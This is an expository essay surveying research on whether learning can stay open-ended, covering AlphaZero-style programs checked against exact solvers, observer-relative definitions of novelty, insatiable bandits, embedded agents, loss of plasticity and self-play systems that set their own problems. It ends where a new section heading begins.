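Nobody has solved Go on a full-sized board, so nobody can say exactly how far the best programs are from perfect. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, therefore trained AlphaZero-type programs on smaller games and compared every move with an exact solver. In Connect Four, 78.5 per cent of the program's moves were among the best available, but it made a mistake in every one of its 60 test games, usually within the first few moves. In positions reached by random play, the share of best moves fell to 59 per cent.

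In Chomp, the program did well on square boards, where a player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one and then mirroring the opponent's moves. On a 10-by-11 board, which has no simple strategy, it found a best move less than half the time. When Kong and colleagues added the solver's answers to its training, it played all 60 games on that board perfectly but made mistakes in 17 per cent of randomly chosen positions. Adding a solver's answers in Connect Four raised the share of best moves to 85 per cent, but the program still didn't play a single perfect game.

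These were Kong and colleagues' own programs, so the percentages don't apply to DeepMind's AlphaZero. They do show that an AlphaZero-style program can stop improving long before it has learned everything about a game. Much stronger programs also have this weakness. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes chess positions in which the best move depends on whether some number is odd or even. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, has trouble finding the win in these positions. In Go, researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

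### Open-endedness depends on the observer

The AlphaGo programs surprised expert players for years, but they would not have surprised a mind that had already solved the game. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. A system is open-ended for an observer if it produces a series of things that are both novel and learnable to that observer. A rival definition depends instead on whether new information remains useful.

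Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The series is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T), which means that something harder to predict always comes later. The series is learnable if ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T, which means that seeing more of the past always helps. Hughes and colleagues admit that this condition is strict and suggest that in practice it might be enough if the error rarely rises.

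Their example is a student reading a laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict. A noisy TV stops being novel once the observer knows that every pattern is equally likely. If somebody keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it stays novel but is no longer learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

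For expert players, AlphaGo passes both tests. Each version plays winning moves that experts would hardly have considered, and experts who study those moves improve their own results against it. An average player eventually can no longer learn from it. Hughes and colleagues also imagine an observer to whom no version of AlphaZero is ever novel, because the observer knows the best strategy for Go and tries to predict only how often each version will win against that strategy.

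A mind with unlimited compute that knows the Game of Life's rule and starting pattern can predict every future generation without error. Its error stays at zero, so it can neither rise, as novelty requires, nor fall, as learnability requires. If the mind didn't know the rule, it could soon work it out by comparing two successive generations of a random board of a million cells. A cell and its eight neighbours have 2^9 = 512 possible combinations of live and dead cells, and each occurs about 2,000 times on such a board.

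The reasoning applies to any closed system that follows a known program from a known starting point, provided each item takes a finite number of steps. This includes AlphaZero's whole training run, if the mind knows the code and the random numbers used in the run. If the program is unknown, unlimited compute no longer guarantees correct predictions. For any program that predicts a string of zeros and ones, somebody could write another that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite digit. The predictor would be wrong every time, but the series would not be open-ended for it either, because its predictions would never improve.

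Greater capacity can also make a system open-ended when it was not before. Hughes and colleagues picture a mouse, a student and a superintelligent alien looking at a series of aircraft designs. The designs are all new to the mouse, but it can't learn from them, while the alien may understand everything and find nothing new. Only the student can keep learning. Similarly, a person who reads increasingly difficult encyclopaedia articles will eventually forget earlier ones as fast as they read new ones, and a mind with a larger memory could go on for longer.

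The definition also depends on what the observer wants to predict, which Hughes and colleagues treat as the observer's choice of what is interesting, so the motivation claim matters here as well as the richness claim. A mind that cares only about the next state of the board will soon have nothing left to learn from the Game of Life. People who wanted to know what kinds of moving pattern were possible didn't find an elementary one that travels like a knight in chess until 2018. A mind with unlimited compute could test every starting pattern up to a given size for any number of generations, so it would finish that search immediately, but other questions would take it longer.

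### Whether a pattern ever dies out

With unlimited compute, a mind could work out what a board will look like after any given number of generations, but not always whether something will ever happen. Gliders can carry signals, and enthusiasts have used them to build logic gates, memory and whole computers, including one that runs Tetris. A pattern on an endless board can run any program and can be built to destroy itself if the program stops. A general method for telling whether a pattern will ever die out would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Running the pattern called Diehard shows that it vanishes after 130 generations, but if a pattern survives forever, running it will never prove that. The same is true of the Busy Beaver machine Antihydra if it never halts.

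Conway suspected that no finite pattern could grow for ever, and he offered fifty dollars for a proof or a counterexample. In November 1970 a team led by Bill Gosper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the money with a gun, a pattern that fires gliders. Every 30 generations, the gun returns to its original shape after sending off one more glider, so the number of live cells has no upper limit. To prove this, the team had to recognise that the gun repeats itself and that the gliders keep moving out of its way. A mind with unlimited compute would need the same kind of argument.

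## Bandit problems and embedded agents: worlds that keep rewarding new knowledge

Anyone who knows the rules of Go can work out the best move with enough computing power. But a gambler facing a row of slot machines has to play them to find out which one pays best, because the answer doesn't follow from anything the gambler already knows. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. An agent repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value, and each choice earns a reward and reveals something about the option chosen.

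Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, use bandits to study when an environment keeps rewarding new knowledge. They measure how much an agent needs to know to earn its reward. Hughes and colleagues instead require a system to keep producing things that are novel and learnable, which Zhu and Van Roy think isn't enough because an agent could do that forever without getting better at anything.

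### Why ordinary bandits run out

The bit-equivalent of a reward is the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to earn that reward on average. If θ stands for the unknown values of the options and A for the agent's choice, the bit-equivalent of reward ρ is

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average.

The mutual information I(θ; A) measures how much the choice A reflects the true values θ. It is zero for an agent that chooses at random.

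Suppose one of 1,024 machines pays a dollar every time, the others pay nothing, and the agent doesn't know which one pays. Choosing at random earns about a tenth of a cent per round and requires no information. To earn a dollar every round, the agent must identify the right machine. Since 1,024 is 2^10, that takes ten yes-or-no answers, or 10 bits. Zhu and Van Roy measure information in nats, which are based on natural logarithms, so they would give the same amount as log 1,024, or about 6.9 nats.

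In a bandit problem with 1,024 machines, an agent never needs more than 10 bits of information to earn any achievable reward, because 10 bits are enough to identify any machine. There may be far more to learn about the machines, but it wouldn't increase the reward. If each machine paid a fixed sum with infinitely many decimal places, a single play would reveal infinitely many digits, but the agent would still only need to know which machine pays the most.

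Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first T rounds, grows at least in proportion to T. A bandit problem with 1,024 options is not open-ended, because the average can never exceed 10 bits. Unlimited compute doesn't change this, because the limit depends only on the number of options.

An infinite row of machines doesn't solve the problem if the machines are unrelated. They all look alike before the agent has tried any, so it can number them in the order it tries them. After T rounds it has tried at most T machines, and naming the best of those takes at most log₂ T bits, which is about 20 bits after a million rounds and 30 after a billion. The agent may go on finding slightly better machines forever, but it has to double the number of rounds to make use of one more bit. Zhu and Van Roy's definition therefore excludes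 some environments in which learning never ends but keeps slowing down.

### A bandit that never runs out

Zhu and Van Roy then construct a bandit that does meet their definition, and call it *insatiable*. It is like a shop with an endless catalogue. Each day the shopkeeper chooses any finite number of products to stock. Each stocked product raises or lowers the daily profit by a fixed amount, but the shopkeeper sees only the total, with random noise added. The products' values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1.

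Stocking an unknown product therefore costs 1 a day on average. But about 16 per cent of products have a positive value, and their average value is about 0.525. A shopkeeper who knows a product's value can stock it only if the value is positive, so knowing the value of one more product adds 0.159 × 0.525, or about 0.083, to the expected daily profit. If one day's trial revealed the value exactly, it would pay for itself in about 12 days.

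A shopkeeper who already knows a thousand products gains as much from learning about another as a beginner does. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected profit requires at least 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) of information, so the knowledge needed grows with the profit.

| Products of known value | Worth stocking, on average | Expected daily profit | Information this profit requires |
|---|---|---|---|
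| 12 | 2 | 1 | at least 3 bits |
| 100 | 16 | 8.3 | at least 24 bits |
| 1,000 | 159 | 83 | at least 240 bits |
| 1,000,000 | about 159,000 | about 83,000 | at least 240,000 bits |

A standard bandit algorithm called Thompson sampling would ruin this shop. It keeps a range of plausible values for every option, draws one value at random from each range, and acts as if the draws were correct. This usually works well, because an option that might be good gets tried now and then. But here every untried product has a 16 per cent chance of a positive draw, so the algorithm would order infinitely many products at once. If the catalogue stopped at 10,000 untried products, the shop would stock about 1,587 and lose about 1,587 that day on average. A longer catalogue would increase the loss. More compute would not help, because the algorithm is already running correctly and the loss comes from trying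 to learn everything at once.

Considering only the first M products avoids the losses, but it leaves only 2^M possible selections, so the bit-equivalent can never exceed M bits. Zhu and Van Roy solve this by letting M grow. Their algorithm divides time into periods, each twice as long as the one before. Within each period, it runs Thompson sampling on a fixed number of products equal to a small fraction of the period's length. Profit and the amount of useful knowledge then both rise roughly in proportion to time. They admit that somebody has to set the schedule in advance, which could make the method fragile in practice.

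They also prove that growth in proportion to time is the best any agent can achieve, because each day's blurred total contains a limited amount of information, however long the agent analyses it. So a mind with unlimited compute would always have something useful to learn from the insatiable bandit, but compute could speed up its learning only to a certain point.

The products are independent, so learning about a million of them doesn't help the shopkeeper predict the next. The shopkeeper's knowledge grows only as a list of brute facts, like the best moves in chess endgames, except that these facts are profitable. If we treat the products' values as a series that an observer tries to predict, the series isn't open-ended in Hughes and colleagues' sense, because earlier values never make later ones easier to predict. Zhu and Van Roy have shown that *useful* learning need never end, but they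 haven't shown the same for understanding.

An environment can be open-ended even if its rewards are limited. In another version of the bandit, Zhu and Van Roy limit the reward to between 0 and 1, so each new product brings the agent a little closer to 1. By their formula, the minimum information required rises by two bits each time the remaining gap halves. An agent that already earns 0.999 can raise its reward by at most 0.001, even though it still has infinitely much to learn, so whether it would keep learning depends on what it wants.

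### Agents inside the world they learn about

The shopkeeper needs an ever larger memory. If they could remember only 1,000 bits about the products, their choices could never reflect more than 1,000 bits, and they would eventually have nothing more to gain from learning, just like an agent that considers only the first 1,000 products.

Some researchers think every real agent is in this position. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Javed and Sutton's *big world hypothesis* that the world will always be too large and complex for an agent to simulate fully. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) conclude that a small agent in a big world must choose carefully what to take in, keep and discard. If the agent can't hold everything at once, it may do better to keep adapting to its current situation than to settle on one fixed strategy.

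Earlier work usually just assumed a limit on the agent, such as a cap on its memory. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit from the fact that an agent is part of its world. Its example is the Game of Life, where a pattern on the board can work as a computer, so a finite patch of cells could be an agent. The cells just outside the patch supply its observations, the cells inside hold what it knows, and the game's ordinary rule carries out its thinking. A larger patch can hold more, but it is still finite and the board is endless, so the agent is always smaller than its world.

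Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal that would keep such an agent learning. They call it *interactivity* and define it with Kolmogorov complexity, K:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour).

An agent scores highly on interactivity only if its future behaviour is complex but follows from its past. An agent that always presses the same button scores close to zero because its future is simple, and so does one that presses buttons at random, because its past doesn't help anyone predict its future. Suppose an agent watches 1,000 coin tosses and later writes out the results in order. Describing what it writes takes about 1,000 bits without its past and very few with it, so the agent scores almost 1,000. If it had room for only 400 results, it would score about 400. Lewandowski and colleagues prove more generally that an agent's capacity sets both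 an upper limit on its interactivity and a minimum that the best agent of that capacity can reach.

The coin example also shows a weakness in the measure. An agent could score well for ever by memorising one random string after another, which is a kind of adaptation but hardly adds to its understanding. Lewandowski and colleagues call it speculative to equate interactivity with the ability to keep adapting.

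### The interactivity experiments

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so the agent's score is based on prediction error instead. Two copies of a program predict the agent's behaviour. One stays frozen while the other keeps learning, and the score is the amount by which learning reduces the error. To score well, the agent must therefore behave in ways that are hard to predict at first but that the predictor can learn.

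In the experiment, the agent had no outside world. At each step it produced a list of 1,000 numbers and observed only that list. A neural network chose the next list by planning ten steps ahead and adjusting itself to raise the score.

Lewandowski and colleagues compared ReLU networks, the standard kind, with linear networks. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs zero when its input is negative, which allows the network to represent complicated relationships. Linear networks lack this cut-off, so several layers can represent only what a single layer could. The ReLU networks soon collapsed and produced lists with no predictable structure. The linear networks kept up their interactivity by producing slowly changing waves, which the predictor could follow only if it kept learning. Making the linear networks wider helped slightly, and making them deeper helped a lot.

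Surprisingly, the simpler kind of network adapted for longer. The networks had at most four layers, but planning ten steps ahead made each behave like a network of up to 40 layers during training. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting instability might explain part of the difference.

They also prove that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. Part of this is true by construction, because once the learning predictor stops learning, it is identical to the frozen one, so the score drops to zero. The proof also applies only to agents that seek interactivity. An embedded agent that sought only to press one button forever would be just as small compared with its world, but would have no reason to adapt to it, as the motivation claim implies.

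### If the embedded agent has unlimited compute

Unlimited computing speed would not make an embedded agent as large as its world, because extra steps add no memory. An embedded agent can't have unlimited speed anyway. Its thinking consists of changes in the world, and Lewandowski and colleagues point out that the world may need several steps to carry out one of the agent's. A mind that completes a trillion steps before the next generation of the board is therefore not part of the board. AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent, also stands outside its environment and has no limit on its capacity. The world would no longer be too big for a mind outside the board with unlimited compute and memory.

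A mind inside the universe could not predict everything about it, however powerful the mind was. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves this without assuming any particular laws of physics. The idea resembles asking somebody, "Will your answer to this question be no?" Either answer is wrong, because "yes" would mean the answer is no, and "no" would mean it isn't. Since a predictor's answer is also an event in the universe, the predictor can't correctly answer every question about the universe in advance. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that this holds even if the universe has finitely many states or the predictor can compute more than any Turing machine.

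This is a real limit on prediction, but the mind can learn little from it. A moment later, the mind can see what it answered, and it gains nothing from having been wrong. Such questions are always unanswerable for the same reason, so they would soon stop being interesting.

Other minds are a more promising source of novelty. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* argues that more compute won't make the world easy to simulate, partly because people will use it to run more complex agents, which must then be simulated too. If every mind in a world becomes more powerful at once, each may find the others as hard to predict as before. This might not last if their compute were unlimited. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about machines that use the same device. An idealised agent with a reflective oracle can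 consider possible worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself, so it may be able to understand them.

### Faster minds and slower news

A mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not also gets less new information for each step of its thinking. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) finds that if an agent and its environment speed up together, nothing changes for either of them. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, but from its own point of view it becomes "deprived of information". Hutter expects the extra thinking to improve its decisions, but suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

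Suppose a mind thinks a million times faster than a person and reads a daily newspaper. It would experience about 2,700 years between issues. It could learn far more from each issue than we could, but no more than the issue contains. If it ran the shop with the endless catalogue, it would have 2,700 years to think about each day's profit, and most of that time would be useless. Hutter imagines a society of simulated people that speeds up without limit, and concludes that they would see the outside world slow to a halt.

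The forum post *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* disputes a bolder claim, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would hypothesize general relativity by the third frame. It argues that there are endlessly many possible universes, and three frames are nowhere near enough to show which one we live in. A mind with unlimited compute could list general relativity among its hypotheses without seeing any apple, since the theory can be written down in a finite number of symbols. But it would need far more than three frames to find out that the theory was right.

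The simulated people would not necessarily stagnate while they waited. Hutter notes that if they knew the program that ran their world, they would have no fundamental physics left to discover, but he expects them to keep developing new inventions, fashions and art. They could also do mathematics, which needs no information from outside. A very fast mind would therefore have to get most of its novelty from subjects it can explore by thinking, or from other minds as fast as itself.

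Hutter also separates speed from intelligence. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, a mind that already played perfectly would gain nothing from speed except more games. He thinks the real world is vastly richer, perhaps without limit, but admits that this argument is hard to make rigorous.

### Learners that lose the ability to learn

Even a steady supply of new and learnable tasks doesn't guarantee growth, because the learner may lose its ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on thousands of tasks, one after another. In each task, the network had to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder, so a network that did worse on later ones must have become worse at learning. Networks that got up to 88 per cent of test pictures right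 on early tasks did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse, by the 2,000th task.

Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*. It differs from forgetting because the network fails at the new task, not just at old ones. Dohare and colleagues found that many of the networks' units had become inactive or duplicates of each other, leaving fewer useful units for learning anything new.

The same thing happened to a simulated ant-like robot that was learning to walk. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot did worse after each change. In another test with constant friction, the robot improved for about 3 million steps and then declined, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. Another learning method continued to improve on the same floor, so the robot hadn't declined because there was nothing left to learn.

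That method, *continual backpropagation*, works like ordinary training, except that it occasionally picks a unit that contributes very little and gives it new random settings. In one experiment, it reset about one unit out of 512 every 200 updates. The networks kept their ability to learn for as long as the researchers tested them, so loss of plasticity is a fault of the usual training methods and not an inevitable result of learning.

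The experiments may also exaggerate the problem, since real-life tasks seldom change so suddenly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, blended each task into the next and found that networks lost much less plasticity. They explain that a small change in the task moves the best solution only slightly, so the network can follow it, whereas a sudden change may leave the network stuck with a poor solution. Sudden changes can't be the whole explanation, because the robot on the unchanging floor lost plasticity too.

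Larger networks last longer. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) per turn. After each full rotation they tested how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. At first, practice with other languages helped most of the models, but eventually every one of them began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. For a model with P parameters (adjustable numbers), not counting those that encode its vocabulary, the decline began after about

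T = 1.3 × 10^−5 × P^0.83 turns.

Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by about 77 per cent. The formula predicts that a model with a billion parameters would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. These predictions go well beyond the experiment, in which the largest model had 314 million parameters. The measured effects were also small, often only a per cent or two. Three of the smaller models also declined when the researchers mixed all eight languages from the start, so sudden changes of language were not necessary for a decline.

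Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that size alone can't prevent the loss, which is right for any model of fixed size. But their formula implies that, for any given amount of training, a large enough model would avoid it, so a mind that could keep adding parameters might keep avoiding it too.

A mind with unlimited compute and memory has a simpler remedy, which is to retrain from scratch. Dohare and colleagues describe how developers usually do this when they have substantial new data, discarding the old network and training another on the old and new data together. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars each time. A mind with unlimited compute that had kept all its data could do it after every observation, so it would never have to learn with a network that had become worse at learning.

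## Systems that set their own problems: where growth continues and where it stalls

A mind that never loses its ability to learn still needs something to learn from. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that this rules out an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rapidly makes itself far more intelligent. He wrote that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". Researchers have since built systems that invent their own problems, and these show how far a mind can overcome that limit by itself.

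### Whether surroundings limit intelligence

Chollet argued that a mind can become more intelligent only if its body and surroundings develop with it. He asked readers to imagine a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would probably have known one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few intellectual challenges. He compared improving only an AI's brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't raise output if nothing else changes.

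Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that every mind needs some experience, but denied that it must need a lot. One of his examples is an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is 1/2 before the first toss and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the rule will come close to that figure within a couple of hundred tosses, so somebody who knew the figure from the start would have only a small advantage.

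His main counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which played Go against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He added that human civilisation also taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens". He saw no strong reason why a more general program couldn't do the same for reasoning or science. But he accepted that a mind's surroundings can slow it down. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, they might make progress only 50 times faster, partly because they would have to run smaller experiments.

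Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because the rules determine who has won and a program's own copy is always an opponent of the right strength. A program meant to get better at science has no such opponent, and often has no way to tell whether it has succeeded.

In 2020 Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, described the disagreement in terms of easy and hard paths to general intelligence. If the paths are easy, training a powerful enough network in any of many different environments will produce general intelligence. If they are hard, only a few environments will produce it, and most networks will get stuck with narrow skills. Ngo was unsure but took hard paths seriously. Researchers had once expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but programs mastered all three without it. Human evolution doesn't settle the question, because only a species that had become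 intelligent could ask it. Ngo imagined giving other animals as many neurons as people have, without increasing the energy they need, and guessed that most species still wouldn't develop advanced mathematics within about a hundred million years.

One commenter objected that the lack of a good Go simulator had never been what stopped people from solving Go. Ngo replied by asking whether researchers would know what to train on if they had 10,000 times as much compute and algorithms from ten years in the future. But he agreed that GPT-3, a language model that had picked up a wide range of skills by learning to predict text, made him think the environment mattered less than he had believed. This weakens the case for hard paths more than it weakens Chollet's argument. GPT-3's environment was a vast collection of human writing, so its success shows that one rich environment was easy to find, but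 not that a mind can do without one.

### How a system can make its own tasks

One possible answer to Ngo's question is to let the system set its own training tasks. One part of the system, the proposer, creates a task, and another part, the solver, attempts it several times. A checker scores the attempts. The system keeps the tasks that the solver gets right only some of the time and trains the solver on them. Often it also trains the proposer to make more tasks of that kind. The loop then repeats with a better solver, for which some of the old tasks are too easy.

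The system favors tasks of medium difficulty because the solver learns by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones, which it can't do if all of them succeed or all of them fail. When the chance of success is p, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a task the solver gets right half the time, 0.09 for one it gets right nine times in ten, and zero for one it always or never gets right.

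An early example is POET, which researchers at Uber built in 2019. It trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. The program altered its courses at random and kept a new one only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also periodically tried walkers from one course on another. Some walkers mastered courses that walkers trained on them from scratch could not complete. People had supplied the physics simulator and the list of obstacles, so POET could combine obstacles in new ways but not invent a new type.

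### Language models that write their own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and solve small programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds 1 turns the input 5 into the output 11. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. The system runs each program in Python to find the right answer and check the model's. The researchers provided only one example, a program that returns its input.

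The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. This reward is highest for tasks the solver can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A puzzle the solver gets right once in ten attempts gives a reward of 0.9, and one it gets right half the time gives 0.5.

A coding model with 7 billion parameters improved from an average of 40.2 to 50.4 on standard tests of coding and mathematics. Its final score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although all the puzzles it trained on were about code.

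The "zero" in the name means only that the exercises didn't come from outside. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of text, and the researchers also supplied Python. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The smallest seemed to level off on puzzles like those it had practised, while the others were still improving after 200 training steps. Learning to choose puzzles contributed little, since the average score fell by only 1.4 points when the researchers left out that part of the training.

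*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used no code runner. It started with two copies of a pretrained model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger's reward is highest when half the answers agree, and the Solver trains only on questions where between three and seven answers agree. A model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests over three rounds, then got worse in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. Larger models improved for longer, but every size tested in longer runs eventually declined.

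### Wrong answers that reinforce themselves

R-Zero declines partly because the Solver's own votes determine which answers count as correct. Huang and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to check those answers. After the first round 79 per cent were right, but after the third only 63 per cent were, because the Challenger's questions had become harder.

Taking more votes wouldn't help where the Solver is usually wrong. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer to a question 60 per cent of the time and the right answer 40 per cent of the time. A majority of 11 votes would pick the wrong answer about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 votes about 98 per cent. With unlimited compute, the vote could pick the wrong answer almost every time. Training then rewards that answer, which makes it more common in the next round.

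Wrong labels explain only part of the decline. In a second check with a different judge, the smallest model began to decline when about 71 per cent of its labels were right, but the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until its share of correct labels fell to 49 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its biases.

Using separate models to write and answer the questions helped. When one model did both, it performed best after one round, and by round three only a third of its labels were correct. Filtering out questions with too much or too little agreement added 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.5 in general reasoning. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes another approach, in which groups of models evaluate each other instead of themselves.

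The strongest evidence for filtering comes from *Survive or Collapse* (2026), which compares it with changes to the reward. A strict filter on which tasks enter training kept the system stable under every reward the researchers tried, even one that rewarded the solver merely for agreeing with itself, and none of the rewards kept it stable without the filter. Giving the proposer access to correct answers made things worse if the solver was still rewarded for agreeing with itself. The proposer then supplied clean, well-formed tasks, on which the solver came to agree with itself fastest, whether or not it was right.

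### Exercises that become repetitive

A proposer that finds one good exercise can get more reward by rewording it slightly. R-Zero discourages this by grouping similarly worded questions and subtracting the group's share of the batch from each question's reward. If a quarter of the questions are alike, each of them loses 0.25 out of a possible 1. Without this penalty, the mathematics score was 3.3 points lower. Absolute Zero instead shows the proposer some of its past puzzles and prompts it to write a different one, which added 3 points on average.

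Such measures delay the decline but have not prevented it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds each, and all of them improved, levelled off and then got worse. One was Absolute Zero's, so having a code runner to check the answers isn't enough to keep a model improving. In a run of R-Zero, they also measured how the model's solutions to 500 test problems changed:

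| Round | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The model kept writing and answering exercises in every round, but by the end it could no longer solve many problems it had solved before, and it had fewer ways to solve the rest.

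Wang and colleagues also looked for a way to see the decline coming. They train a small language model on the exercises and answers from one round, and measure how much harder it finds the next round's text to predict:

gain = average difficulty of the new round − average difficulty of the old round.

If the small model fitted the old round perfectly, the gain would equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new round differs from the old, plus the change in entropy, or unpredictability. In all six runs, the gain dropped close to zero one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

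They call this quantity "learnable information gain", but the name overstates what it measures. Pages of random letters would score very highly even though, like the static on the noisy TV, they contain nothing to learn. The two terms could also cancel out if the new exercises were different but more predictable. The measure is still a useful warning when the exercises are sensible. Stopping once it had stayed low for two rounds raised the average accuracy of the six methods from 39.0 to 46.3 per cent.

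Stopping early avoids the decline but doesn't raise the plateau. After the loop had stopped, Wang and colleagues raised it by adding outside problems that resembled the model's failures, which increased its mathematics average by another 2.1 points. *SPADE* (2026) similarly describes a system called PasoDoble that bases its problems on a store of existing knowledge and keeps improving past the point where R-Zero levels off. As the richness claim predicts, the models in both cases could still learn, but not much more from their own exercises.

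### Theorems that are hard but teach nothing

In formal mathematics, a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof, so a prover can't be rewarded for a wrong one. Minimo (2024) trains a conjecturer and a prover together, starting from only axioms. STP (2025) starts with a pretrained language model and bases its conjectures on theorems it has already proved. Neither system needs a person to check its proofs, but the checker can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving.

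Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that, in long runs, a conjecturer rewarded only for difficulty learns to write needlessly complicated statements. To prevent this, they added a Guide, which scores each invented problem for clarity and for relevance to a problem the system hasn't yet solved. The conjecturer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score, so it gets almost no reward for a hard but pointless problem.

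The system started with a pretrained prover of 7 billion parameters and 3,323 problems that people had written and software had translated into Lean. For each unsolved problem, the conjecturer wrote an easier, related one, and the solver made eight attempts at each. After 6.3 million attempts, the system had solved more of the 3,323 problems than a prover with 671 billion parameters solved in four tries at each. It also solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 problems that ordinary training, without invented problems, never solved.

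Without the Guide, the conjecturer increasingly strung claims together with "or". Fewer than 10 per cent of the original problems had conclusions of this kind, but eventually over 80 per cent of the invented ones did, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver had more solvable exercises than before but made less progress on the original problems. The invented conclusions closely resemble Barkeshli and colleagues' silly example of true statements joined by "and".

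Bailey and colleagues estimate where progress would end by fitting a curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R(C) is the share of problems solved after C attempts, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as C grows. C_mid marks the halfway point, and B sets how quickly the curve rises. The estimated ceiling was 67.1 per cent with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it. The difference is small, since the estimate itself varied by about 1.1 per cent when the researchers left out some of the data. If the curve is right, about 1,090 problems would remain unsolved after any number of attempts. But a formula of this shape always levels off, so fitting it to the data can't show that a plateau exists, only estimate how high it would be.

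Other versions of the system stalled sooner. A conjecturer that never saw the unsolved problems wrote many difficult problems of its own, but these didn't help the solver at all with the original list. An untrained conjecturer, like the one in DeepMind's AlphaProof, did better until the solver had learned most of what it could from that conjecturer's problems. A different training method made the solver so consistent that it solved each problem either every time or never. The conjecturer got no reward in either case, so it stopped learning too.

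*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a task for what it would teach instead of for its difficulty. The proposer gets a higher reward if training on its task would shift the solver's parameters in the direction that helps with a set of reference problems. In Lean, the references were proofs the solver had already found, and the proposer learned to copy them because a copy is the closest match. Giving more weight to novelty reduced the copying. The system then covered as many problems as a system rewarded for difficulty had covered in 150 rounds, using 40 per cent less computing time. This result shows a gain in speed but doesn't show that the system would have levelled off any higher.

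### Formal mathematics as an endless supply

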